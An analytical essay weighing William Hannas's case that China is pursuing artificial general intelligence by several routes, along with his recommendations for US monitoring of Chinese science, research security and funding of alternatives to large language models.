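# William Hannas's recommendations for US policy on Chinese AGI research

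## Who is William Hannas, and what does he say China is doing?

William C. Hannas analyzes Chinese science and technology. He is lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research organization that studies the security effects of new technologies, and he previously worked for the CIA. Since 2020, he and a small group of co-authors, chiefly CSET's China specialist Huey-Meei Chang, have argued that China is seriously pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks. They say that China is trying several routes to AGI at once and that the United States cannot clearly tell how far any of them has progressed. Most of their recommendations for US policy depend on this account being roughly right.

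Hannas described his career to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2023, in testimony on *managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* and on China's progress toward AGI. At the CIA he managed the agency's use of open-source Chinese scientific material, which in intelligence work means papers, patents, official notices and anything else the public can obtain, not open-source software. He also built a program there to track the movement of American technology to China. He later wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) with James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, and edited *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021) with Didi Kirsten Tatlow. He was a founding member of CSET, which opened in January 2019, and edited *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Chang.

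### Several routes at once

American discussion of AGI is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that train on vast amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are all built on LLMs. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says many people regard LLMs as "a, or the, pathway" to AGI. Hannas told the subcommittee that Chinese scientists recognize at least two other pathways. One is brain-inspired AI, which copies mechanisms of the brain more closely than ordinary neural networks do. The other is the brain-computer interface, a device that picks up electrical signals from the brain for a computer to interpret, and in some versions sends signals back. Its more ambitious backers hope to join human brains and AI in one continuously improving system.

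Embodied AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated environment, for example through a robot, was added to the list later. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring it as an alternative to large models. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) described a nationwide move toward it.

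Zhu Songchun is the scientist who best fits Hannas's account. He was a professor at UCLA before returning to China, where he now runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020. Hannas testified that BIGAI aimed to employ 1,000 people and that Zhu ranks the pursuit of AGI with China's development of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites. BIGAI is part of what Hannas called a counter-trend in Chinese AI, which aims at "big tasks with small data", roughly the reverse of how LLMs learn. An institute with that name and planned size suggests that someone in the Chinese state cares about AGI, but it is weak evidence of what the leadership wants.

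Hannas told Congress in 2023 that China wanted AGI and, with it, the first-mover advantage, meaning the lasting lead that whoever gets there first might gain. China's cabinet, the State Council, had opened its 2017 AI plan with the goal of building "a first-mover advantage in artificial intelligence development", as translated by Hannas, Chang and colleagues in *China AI-Brain Research* (2020). In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021), Hannas and Chang linked the phrase to a state-backed plan to model human cognition. But the sentence in the 2017 plan is about AI in general, and much of the argument over Hannas's work is about whether readers of Chinese policy are justified in making the small inference from AI to AGI.

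### What the 2020 and 2023 studies counted

The 2020 study tested whether a Chinese effort to "merge" AI with neuroscience, under way since 2016, was real. All neural networks owe something to the brain, so Hannas and his co-authors concentrated on work in which researchers write accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes and run them on computers. They read government plans and a dozen papers by leading scientists, and found 30 institutions doing this work. These institutions dated from 2013 on average, four years earlier than China's new AI colleges and institutes, which suggested to them that the interest in brains came before the official enthusiasm for AI.

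They also searched a database of Chinese journals and found 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019, with the yearly count rising from 8 to 112. To find out whether this was serious research, they sorted the papers' keywords by hand into ten categories that experts associate with the hard problems of the field, such as continual learning (picking up a new task without forgetting the old ones), planning and imagination. Of the 561 papers, 352 fitted at least one category. Keywords show what people were working on, but not whether it worked. Hannas and colleagues found no breakthroughs in the published literature and rated the likelihood of China reaching AGI soon as low.

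The survey in the same study is much weaker evidence. The team wrote to nearly 850 researchers in early 2020, during the Chinese Spring Festival and the outbreak of COVID-19, and got 49 complete responses. Some 74 percent of respondents thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI (83 percent of the specialists in the field, 64 percent of the others), and most of those who expected AGI thought it was more than ten years away. Almost all respondents (96 percent) wanted international agreements on AI safety. The sample is small (the 83 percent is only 20 specialists), and scientists willing to answer 42 questions from an American research center may differ from those who didn't respond. The team reasonably called the survey exploratory.

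*China's Advanced AI Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (July 2022), identified 20 organizations with a focus on AGI, based on their public statements. Those statements might not reflect the work being done, so Hannas, Chang, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou checked them against actual research in *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in July 2023. They listed a dozen areas where AI fell short of human abilities or where brain science might help, among them memory, common-sense reasoning and embodiment. They ran search terms in Chinese and English, had an expert sift the results, and used the names and funding codes in the best papers to search again. They did much of this by hand. English-language journals print Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, where many different names are spelled the same way, and the team could not recover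 the Chinese characters for 30 percent of the first authors in such journals.

The team ended up with 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, and extracted from them the names of 1,760 Chinese authors, 370 Chinese institutions and 62 foreign ones. Seventeen of the 20 organizations from the year before appeared, averaging 25 papers each, compared with about 4 for Chinese institutions as a whole. So the organizations that talked about AGI were mostly also publishing research on its components. CSET found the heaviest concentration in Beijing, where five institutions, including BIGAI, accounted for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. That figure adds up the five institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them may be counted twice. Foreign institutions played a smaller part. Sixty-six papers listed an American affiliation, and UCLA, where Zhu had run a laboratory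 for 18 years, appeared far more often than any other foreign institution.

The 850 papers don't show what share of Chinese AI research concerns AGI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and other routine applications. The team said that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgments behind the selection. The study is good evidence that Chinese scientists at many institutions are working on every ingredient of AGI the team could name. It is poor evidence about priorities, because a laboratory that only wanted a better warehouse robot would also study perception, planning and learning from few examples.

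### Does Beijing want AGI?

Sceptics dispute Hannas's account of China's priorities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, almost directly contradicts what Hannas had told a different committee less than three years before. By contrast, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that AGI has moved since 2017 from an implicit aim to an explicit goal of policy. Johnson does not cite Hannas, though he relies on some of the same documents.

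Chan and Johnson rely on the same main evidence, the 2017 plan and the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council elaborated in August 2025. Chan reads both as programs for putting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The AI Plus targets support his reading because they are for adoption, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the commentary in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The same commentary gives "no" as the prevailing expert answer to whether China is pursuing AGI. Johnson is most convincing on local government. Beijing's city authorities and two national ministries backed BIGAI in 2020, and the city issued measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths" toward AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI action plan, and Shanghai announced AGI "innovation tasks" in April 2025. At the national level Johnson has to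 infer more. He concedes that Xi Jinping did not use the term AGI when he addressed the Politburo on AI in 2018, and the passages he quotes from the AI Plus document concern software agents and large models, capabilities he calls "AGI-adjacent".

In the spring of 2023, however, the Politburo did speak of developing AGI. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* is a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, in which the believer cites this statement. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, by a regular participant in expert dialogues between China, the United States and Europe, describes official Chinese statements as more cautious than the American debate, a caution consistent with both the believer's position and the sceptic's.

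Spending figures support the sceptics, though less strongly than they first appear to. Chan points out that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that an earlier Chinese AI "megaproject" amounted to $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. But Chan attributes part of the gap to American export controls and scarce capital, so it doesn't only reflect China's intentions. And if Hannas is right that some routes to AGI need far less computing power, a shortage of giant data centers is weak evidence that China isn't pursuing them. That argument also makes his claim hard to refute, because low spending would no longer count against it. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues tried to total the state's budget for brain-related AI but gave up because they couldn't see enough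 of the funding streams.

Hannas gives more weight than Chan does to what scientists say. The December 2025 report quotes a dozen or so senior figures, including Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, who wants China to develop AGI "in multiple ways". Chan acknowledges that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he distinguishes them from policymakers. Wu's career suggests that the distinction is less clear. But scientists everywhere have reason to describe their own specialty as the path to a major breakthrough, particularly when a government is awarding grants.

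China's work on robots is consistent with both Chan's account and Hannas's. Chan counts humanoid robots as part of integrating AI into the physical world, which in Chan's view is one of the races China is running instead of the race to AGI. Hannas and his co-authors see the same robots as a step toward AGI. Analysts at the German institute MERICS list economic growth and military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI, then add AGI with "possibly" in parentheses. That caution seems about right, and Hannas and his colleagues come close to it in their December 2025 report, where they concede that embodied AI may "simply lead to greater functionality for robots".

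### The reply, and the charge of alarmism

Hannas and Chang have answered doubters on two points, the first of which is the meaning of the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has noted that official uses of it are therefore ambiguous. When Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat asked the pair about myths and misinformation, they began with this issue. They said their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is persuasive for scientific papers, where the parentheses make the meaning clear. It is less persuasive for a ministry's notice about "general large models" in manufacturing, where the everyday meaning of "general" fits well.

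They also argue that the sceptics have posed a false choice between practical applications and AGI. According to the December 2025 report, influential Chinese scientists and officials see "no contradiction" between the two, and many of the scientists think that putting AI to work in the physical world is the best way to reach AGI. Applications can also pay for research. In China's brain program, they say, revenue from medical treatments funds neuroscience aimed at advanced AI. Johnson independently reaches the same conclusion. If they are right, Chan's long list of deployments is not evidence for or against an AGI program, because a government would produce the same list whether it wanted AGI or only the applications. Large and sustained state funding for work with no commercial use in sight could distinguish the two aims. BIGAI may be an example of such funding, but neither side has good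 enough data to show how typical it is.

Some people suspected that Americans exaggerate Chinese AI before this dispute began. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that China's prowess was overstated and that misinformation could lead the United States to overreact. In June 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he saw few signs of Beijing directing a national push for AGI. He thought that talk of a race served Western corporate interests, though he acknowledged that he had no view into Chinese defense work. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published by The Wire China that September, called the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". These critics dispute Hannas's premise but do not address him. Many people who draw cruder conclusions than his share that premise.

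Some of his language does invite the charge of alarmism, though the alarm in his work is mostly about American ignorance. He told Congress that Chinese technology transfer and Chinese AI had "fascinated—and terrified" him for decades, and he called American monitoring of foreign science "pathetic". His studies are calmer in tone. In 2020 he and his co-authors judged the brain program worthy of "respect and cooperation", and in 2023 they welcomed contact with Chinese scientists on AI safety. In an earlier interview with Kuo, Hannas said his greatest concern was that China's rulers would probably use AI to keep themselves in power, which is a different fear from losing a race.

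On the evidence so far, a modest version of his claim holds up: Chinese public bodies pay for research that they themselves call AGI research, along several routes. The stronger version, that AGI is the aim around which the leadership organizes its AI policy, remains unproven, and on spending and national targets Chan has the better of it. Hannas and his co-authors ask four things of the United States:

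- Monitor foreign science systematically through open sources, in a new National Science and Technology Analysis Center.
- Support research on routes to AGI other than LLMs.
- Protect American research and technology against unwanted transfer to China.
- Pay attention to the values that Chinese developers, and the Party, build into AI systems.

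## How would the United States watch Chinese AI research and protect its own?

Hannas's first request is for a government center that would collect and analyze public material on science and technology worldwide and explain it to American officials. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a short memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues from September 2020, proposed the center mainly because of China's rise. Officials would use its findings to decide which research to fund or stop funding, find foreign partners, plan hiring, and notice when American technology was leaving the country against American interests. Partner organizations could offer similar help to companies and civil society.

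The memo recommends an independent body like the National Science Foundation, outside the intelligence agencies. One reason is that those agencies work under Title 50 of the US Code, which makes it hard for them to share information with outsiders or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. A center that couldn't say whether a Chinese laboratory was ahead of an American one, or warn the American one, would be of limited use. But independence raises a problem that the memo does not discuss. Anyone who tracks technology transfer will read about scientists and associations inside the United States, many of them Chinese American, and a new civilian office would need rules for handling that information from the start.

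Hannas gives two reasons for not leaving this job to the intelligence agencies. Hannas, who used to manage this work at the CIA, told the House subcommittee in 2023 that Congress funds the agencies to collect secrets through particular channels, such as human sources and intercepted signals, so they treat open sources as an "enabler" of secret work. He also said that since the Cold War they have ranked foreign science below terrorism, economics, political leaders and military plans. A commission set up by Congress had reported much the same in 2013. In *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, Hannas and Chang (2023) told senators that December that neither problem had improved. Their evidence for the decade after 2013 is mainly their own experience, and they would naturally want more funding for their old specialty.

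### Who would own it?

Hannas and his colleagues have changed their minds several times about who should do the monitoring. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), Hannas and Chang recommended a task force with access to both secret and public information, under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies. The 2020 memo proposed the independent center instead. In July 2022 Hannas and colleagues complained that joint task forces have "half-lives measured in months", which is a fair criticism of the 2019 plan. In September 2023 Hannas still preferred a center outside the intelligence community but would accept a separate unit under the DNI. Such a unit would probably face the legal limits that the independent center was meant to avoid.

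Hannas and Chang say the obstacle is "ownership". They told the senators that committees in both chambers liked the idea but could not settle who would run it. No intelligence agency was suited to the job, and in 2022 they had seen no will to create and fund a new organization. In their December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues do not name the center in their recommendations. They ask for "a broad monitoring effort", perhaps modeled on China's, and for prompt collaboration among allies. They seem to have changed the proposal to find any organization willing to host the work.

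Germany, a US ally, already has a small version of such a center. Its research ministry funds a three-year China Tech Observatory at MERICS, which produced Chang, Arcesati and Junusova's *Embodied AI* (2026). The observatory covers China's progress in critical technologies generally and advises business as well as government, much as the American center would.

### From Chinese documents to a warning

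The July 2022 study is the best guide to the center's daily work. Hannas and colleagues began with a list of about 30 Chinese organizations working on advanced AI. They added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and author details from Chinese journals. They put all this into a database that links people and organizations, so an analyst can see who works where and who publishes with whom.

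The team built a prototype "watchboard" on top of the database, meant to flag signs of progress toward AGI. It relies on three lists. The first contains general signs, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, a prominent researcher who drops out of sight, or an increase in the breeding of laboratory monkeys. The second names research topics that might be worrying, and the third contains Chinese and English keywords, which the team wanted to hold to between 100 and 200. Software periodically searches for the keywords in the database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and on the internet and news feeds. A match produces an alert, and an analyst who reads Chinese decides whether it matters.

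The study's success was finding signs of AGI research at Xiamen University, which a 2017 survey of the world's AGI programs had dropped from its list. Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project there from 2008 until 2011, and papers on AGI topics fell off only temporarily after it ended. In 2021, Hannas and colleagues searched their database and the internet and found a revived AI institute at the university. One professor there said the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", AI's loss of old skills. They also counted 93 papers co-written with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and 24 with Baidu, three companies that had AGI programs. They concluded that Xiamen was moving back toward AGI research, "if it ever left it", although they had not found a "hot" program.

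That warning is modest, because the joint papers show contact between the university and the companies, but Tencent works on many things besides AGI. It also came from analysts who went looking because they already knew about de Garis, not from the watchboard.

Wuhan, which the team missed, makes a better case for the system. In 2020 they noticed that China's main science foundation had given two brain researchers at a Wuhan university about $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when comparable grants averaged under $120,000, but they left both grants out of their totals as outliers. They also overlooked Wuhan University's School of Information Management, which ranked first in the country for AI papers in 2015 and second in 2020. And they missed the news in May 2021, when a large AI computing center opened in the city and a state institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "Wuhan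 General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The watchboard's list of signs includes unusual budgets and concentrations of computing power, so a working version would probably have flagged the city earlier. But budgets, buildings and better chips would also set off alarms all over China, and one hit and one miss aren't enough to estimate how many of those alarms would be false.

Hannas and colleagues proposed starting with eleven people: six linguists, a database manager, a software engineer, an editor, a project manager and someone to deal with outside experts. This would be cheap by the standards of US intelligence, and they offered to give their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organization.

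### A hundred thousand against a hundred

Hannas and Chang told the senators that the United States had "probably fewer than 100" analysts of Chinese science with the necessary language skills, while some 100,000 Chinese specialists monitored foreign science. The two figures aren't directly comparable. *China's STI Operations*, the pair's study published by CSET in January 2021, describes the 100,000 as collectors, analysts and field operatives at national and local levels and in every discipline, whose work includes acquiring technology. The American figure covers only people who know Chinese science and read Chinese, so it leaves out analysts who follow research in other countries or who follow China through translations. Hannas and Chang don't give the equivalent Chinese figure, which would be the number of specialists in American science who read English.

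The totals are also uncertain. Chhabra and colleagues put the Chinese staff at "more than 60,000" in 2020. The later figure comes from a 2019 article in a Chinese information-science journal, and the American one appears to be the authors' estimate.

China's commitment to monitoring foreign science is better documented than the ratio. Its monitoring system dates from the 1950s, helped China develop nuclear weapons, supports more than a dozen professional journals and has direct access to the officials who set science policy. In remarks to Bloomberg that CSET reproduced, Hannas called gathering open-source material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort to collect the world's science.

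### How much would the center see?

Papers and plans show what people intend better than what they can do. Hannas and colleagues accept much of this. In 2022 they said they were trying to establish who was taking which steps toward AGI, and that measures of progress would have to come later. In December 2025 they asked for someone to benchmark Chinese claims, and admitted that a few analysts reading the open literature get only a "fractional view". Americans can now learn more about Chinese language models by testing them than by reading about them, because Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. The center would add most in fields such as brain-inspired AI, where there is no product to test, but published claims are also hardest to check there.

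Chinese sources may also be becoming less available. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of Chinese science policy. Hannas's team includes disappearances in its list of signs, but a keyword search won't reveal whether a researcher who stops publishing has joined a secret program, moved to a company or retired.

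The shortage of linguists matters less than it did. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues called the Chinese script a kind of "soft encryption" that keeps outsiders from the best material. Language models now translate and sort Chinese documents quickly, so one analyst can cover far more material. Software was already helping in 2021, when Zachary Arnold and others at CSET used machine learning on Chinese web pages to find AI companies. Two good commercial datasets had not labeled most of these companies as AI companies. The result shows that software can do a lot of the reading and that the Chinese-language web contains information the usual data miss. But people who know which laboratories are worth worrying about are still scarce.

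Other American organizations have begun to do some of this work. The think-tank report *Red Lines* assesses systems from seven Chinese developers and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Congressional investigators also use Chinese-language sources. The remaining argument for a permanent center is that it would provide continuity. Hannas and Chang complained that existing efforts were sporadic and that people forgot the results within days.

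### What Washington has done

Congress came closest to the idea in June 2023. Bennet, Young and Warner (2023), in *The Global Technology Leadership Act*, argued that no federal body was responsible for comparing American technology with China's, although the Pentagon makes such comparisons for ships and aircraft. They proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare the two countries' technology. Congress Docket's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023) shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on June 8, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

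Interest has revived since, mostly in the intelligence committees. In July, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee had approved a bill with open-source intelligence among its priorities. This partly vindicates Hannas, but committee approval is an early step, and he had warned against relying on stronger open-source work inside the agencies. The same month, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials had told the committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft. There is no public sign of the center Hannas proposed.

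### Eighteen measures

Second, Hannas asks for research security, meaning protection against theft, undisclosed foreign ties and unwanted transfer. Hannas and Chang explained in the 2019 study why this is difficult. They sorted China's ways of acquiring technology into legal ones, such as buying it or enrolling students; illegal ones, such as spying or breach of contract; and "extralegal" ones, whose legality nobody can judge because nobody monitors them. They judged that the main routes for AI were not illegal, and doubted that any mix of persuasion and penalties would make China give them up.

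Hannas and Chang appended 18 measures to the 2023 House testimony, which they described as CSET's current recommendations. There are three in each of six groups:

| Group | What the measures ask for |
|---|---|
| Laws and guidelines | Define which dealings endanger security; write clear rules on transfers to "at risk" countries; set disclosure rules for grant recipients and refuse money to projects tied to those countries' militaries or influence organizations |
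| Data and monitoring | Create the center; order intelligence agencies to warn of transfers; publish databases of public universities' overseas funding and of foreign entities with a record of theft |
| Institutions | Create a senior White House technology post; give it staff to prevent harmful transfers; equip law enforcement and grant agencies to act |
| National science base | Build talent and commercialize research; help foreign researchers stay and become citizens; ask multinationals to consider their home country's interests |
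| Outreach | Warn companies, universities and foreign students of the risks; brief universities on talent programs; form a consortium of democracies |
| Talent programs and support groups | Ban grant holders from joining them; widen foreign-agent registration; have research organizations update their policies |

The most consequential measures concern people who receive American research money. Chinese talent programs pay scientists abroad to return to China, or sometimes to stay abroad and send information back. Hannas testified that in 2020 he found more than a hundred participants in one of these programs, the Thousand Talents Plan, who were supporting Chinese AI.

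Congress had already acted on disclosure and talent programs when Hannas testified. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 required applicants for federal research grants to disclose their other sources of support, including foreign ones. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred participants in "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards. Hannas proposed a broader ban that would cover every talent program identified with a designated country, as well as the "technology support groups" that such countries favor. He would also cut off projects linked to those countries' militaries. Such projects have persisted. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a "pervasive" pattern of taxpayer-funded research with institutions tied to China's defense industry.

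Hannas wants the Foreign Agents Registration Act to cover members of talent programs and people who broker technology for foreign states. The 1938 act mainly covers political and publicity work for foreign clients, and it exempts genuine academic and scientific activity. This recommendation has made the least progress, and Congress does not appear to have widened the act as he proposes.

Agencies have made more progress on outreach and oversight, which need no new law. In 2019, Hannas and Chang wanted the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to coordinate outreach, and the Washington Times (2025) reported on the center's 40-page guide for universities. The Energy Department set up a research-security office in 2023, though the House Select Committee on the CCP complains in *Containment Breach* that it did so years after the evidence was public.

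### Would the measures have stopped Zhu Songchun?

Zhu, the head of BIGAI, is the obvious test of Hannas's proposals for protecting US research. Hannas told Congress that Zhu had received funds from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He gave no amounts or dates, and he did not say that Zhu had hidden anything or belonged to a talent program while receiving the money.

Without those facts, the case proves little about the rules. If Zhu had undisclosed Chinese commitments during a grant, disclosure rules might have exposed them, and a ban might have forced him to choose. If he had none, neither measure would have stopped him, and he could still have left UCLA with everything he had learned there. Only the recommendation to keep foreign researchers addresses that second possibility, but a professor so long established at UCLA presumably did not leave because he lacked a visa.

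That call is in tension with the proposed ban. The 2019 study, which recommended special visas for AI talent and an end to country-based caps, said that Sino-American professional associations vary a good deal and that some are loosely organized guilds. One claimed 21,000 members. Requiring scientists to leave such groups to keep their grants would affect many people who have transferred nothing, and some of them could decide to work elsewhere.

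Emily Weinstein, a colleague of Hannas's at CSET, raised this kind of concern in 2021. She and her co-author Ainikki Riikonen called the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions that began in 2018, counterproductive to American innovation. The share of China's international research collaborations that included American scientists has also fallen, from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter by the time of The Strategist's analysis, *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. This is only indirect evidence that people are leaving, because joint papers can become rarer without anyone leaving, and China's own policies may account for some of the fall.

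Limiting contact can also make monitoring harder. Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that blanket limits deprive Americans of a view of the scientific frontier. Scientists who work with a Chinese laboratory often know whether its results are any good, which an analyst can't learn from a database of papers. The appendix does recommend that the government encourage collaboration and balance security against free exchange. Narrow disclosure rules fit that aim much better than a ban on joining associations.

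### The route that the list leaves out

None of the 18 measures mentions distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described millions of exchanges and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

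Developers everywhere use distillation, and Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, calls it a legitimate technique. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model when the owner's terms forbid it. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusation as an extension of an old American story about Chinese theft and predicts that it will lead to new export controls and sanctions.

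In 2019 Hannas and Chang foresaw that AI transfers might become harder to detect as physical access became less necessary. Their categories can cover distillation, since they list breach of contract and reverse engineering among illegal transfers. But the 18 measures deal mostly with grants, universities, recruiters and travelers, and a company that distills a model needs none of these. Chinese papers and official notices would be unlikely to reveal distillation. The best evidence is in the American companies' records of who queried their models. Those companies are also best placed to stop distillation, by checking who their customers are and cutting off suspicious accounts.

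## Should the United States fund routes to AGI other than large language models?

Hannas and his co-authors also want the US government to fund AGI research that does not depend on LLMs. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) argues that LLMs have defects that more data and computing power will not fix. It also argues that the US companies selling LLMs have crowded out research on other approaches, while China builds LLMs but keeps other approaches going with state money. It recommends that Washington replace what it calls a "monoculture" with government and institutional support for several approaches.

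Hannas and his colleagues worried most about LLMs' weakness at reasoning. LLM developers hoped that an ability to reason would emerge as the models' predictions improved, but Hannas's group saw no theoretical basis for that hope. They thought OpenAI's 2024 model o1 worked by writing out intermediate steps, and that such tricks did not supply the missing core "reasoning engine". They said LLMs hallucinate (make plausible false statements) because a neural network fills the gaps between the things it has learned and, unlike a brain, does not store facts separately from its guesses. They also complained about LLMs' cost and power use. They accepted that add-on programs could repair some faults, such as bad arithmetic, and that a network of specialized systems would be more like a brain than a single model is.

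Their evidence for crowding out is thin. It consists mainly of a podcast remark by the AI researcher François Chollet that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", a venture capital figure (over $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, more than double the year before) and a news article in *Nature* about academic research. None of these shows how much American research there is on other approaches or whether it has shrunk.

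Private money has since gone to some of the alternatives. Chang and colleagues at MERICS list several Western efforts to build "world models", which represent the physical surroundings a robot or car must act in. These include projects at World Labs in San Francisco, AMI Labs in Paris, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Google DeepMind also originated the leading type of AI model for robots, and Chinese teams still look to American research for advances in robot intelligence. These examples weaken the complaint that American AI research is a monoculture of large language models. The complaint is probably more accurate about brain-inspired AI, because that field has fewer products to sell.

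### What the Chinese scientists said, and what they published

As evidence that China is pursuing several routes to AGI, Hannas and colleagues quote nine or ten senior scientists. Some of them reject LLMs as a route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, compares China's achievements with LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Others are much less critical. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu, thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go" but will not guarantee AGI, and that studying the brain may help. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine large models with brain-inspired and embodied AI. The quotations show wide doubt that LLMs alone will be enough, which many American researchers would share, but they don't show wide agreement that LLMs are a dead end.

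The team then looked for the same doubts in Chinese research. They searched CSET's collection of scholarly papers for work from 2021 onward that mentioned both AGI and LLMs and had mainly Chinese authors. This search found 35 papers, and web searches, mostly of Chinese institutes' sites, added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of Chinese work on the problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

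A selection like this can show that such work exists and who does it, but not how common it is, because the team chose papers that address LLMs' problems and did not compare them with Chinese AI research as a whole or with a similar American sample. A similar search of American papers would surely have found many on the failings of LLMs too.

Judging by their titles, more than half of the 24 papers on the list are about testing, using or improving language models, not replacing them. One presents ChatGPT as opening a new "paradigm space" for economics. The clearest alternatives appear in a few papers on spiking neural networks, whose units send brief, timed pulses as brain cells do, and in one on a chip that computes with light. Zhu is an author of at least six of the 24, so at least a quarter of this evidence comes from him and his co-authors.

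Hannas later told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large language models. He based this on the number of funding items in official documents for 2024 and 2025, and he said that nobody knows the real amounts. Counting items can mislead, since one computing center can cost more than a hundred laboratory grants. Even if he is right, most of the state's AGI money still goes to large models. The newspaper adds that American export controls on chips have pushed Chinese researchers toward other designs, so China may be funding alternatives partly out of necessity.

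### The solar panel analogy

Hannas and colleagues compare a Chinese bet on alternative AI to the country's rise in solar power. Early this century, China's government decided to lead the industry. Investment brought innovation and economies of scale, and China now makes at least 75 percent of the world's panels.

The comparison with solar panels is weak for AGI. Solar panels already worked when China decided to make them, so the task was to manufacture a known product better and in greater numbers. Anyone could measure whether a new panel was cheaper or more efficient than the last. A government can't get economies of scale from an idea that doesn't work yet, and nobody knows whether a spiking network or a robot that learns like a child will ever lead to AGI.

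It is a much better guide to the robot industry. According to Chang and colleagues, China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, and companies such as Unitree can sell theirs for less than half what foreign rivals charge. In *Embodied AI*, Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi and Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace draw a similar parallel with electric cars. Chinese provinces competed to subsidize carmakers and wasted a great deal of money, but the resulting industry leads the world. The United States may well have reason to worry about a repeat in robots, though that would be a reason for industrial policy, not for AGI research.

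### The embodied AI study

Embodied AI is the alternative with the most visible backing in China. In their December 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues traced official support for it back to 2023, when Beijing's city government named it among the new paths to AGI. It then moved up through the system:

| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Industry ministry | Calls for a humanoid robot "brain" built on large AI models |
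| April 2024 | Haidian district, Beijing | Publishes a three-year plan for embodied AI |
| October 2024 | National Library of Standards | Issues a scale for grading embodied AI, with AGI as the top grade |
| February 2025 | Beijing city government | Plans for 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Includes embodied AI in the annual government work report for the first time |
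| October 2025 | Party Central Committee | Lists it among technologies for faster development |

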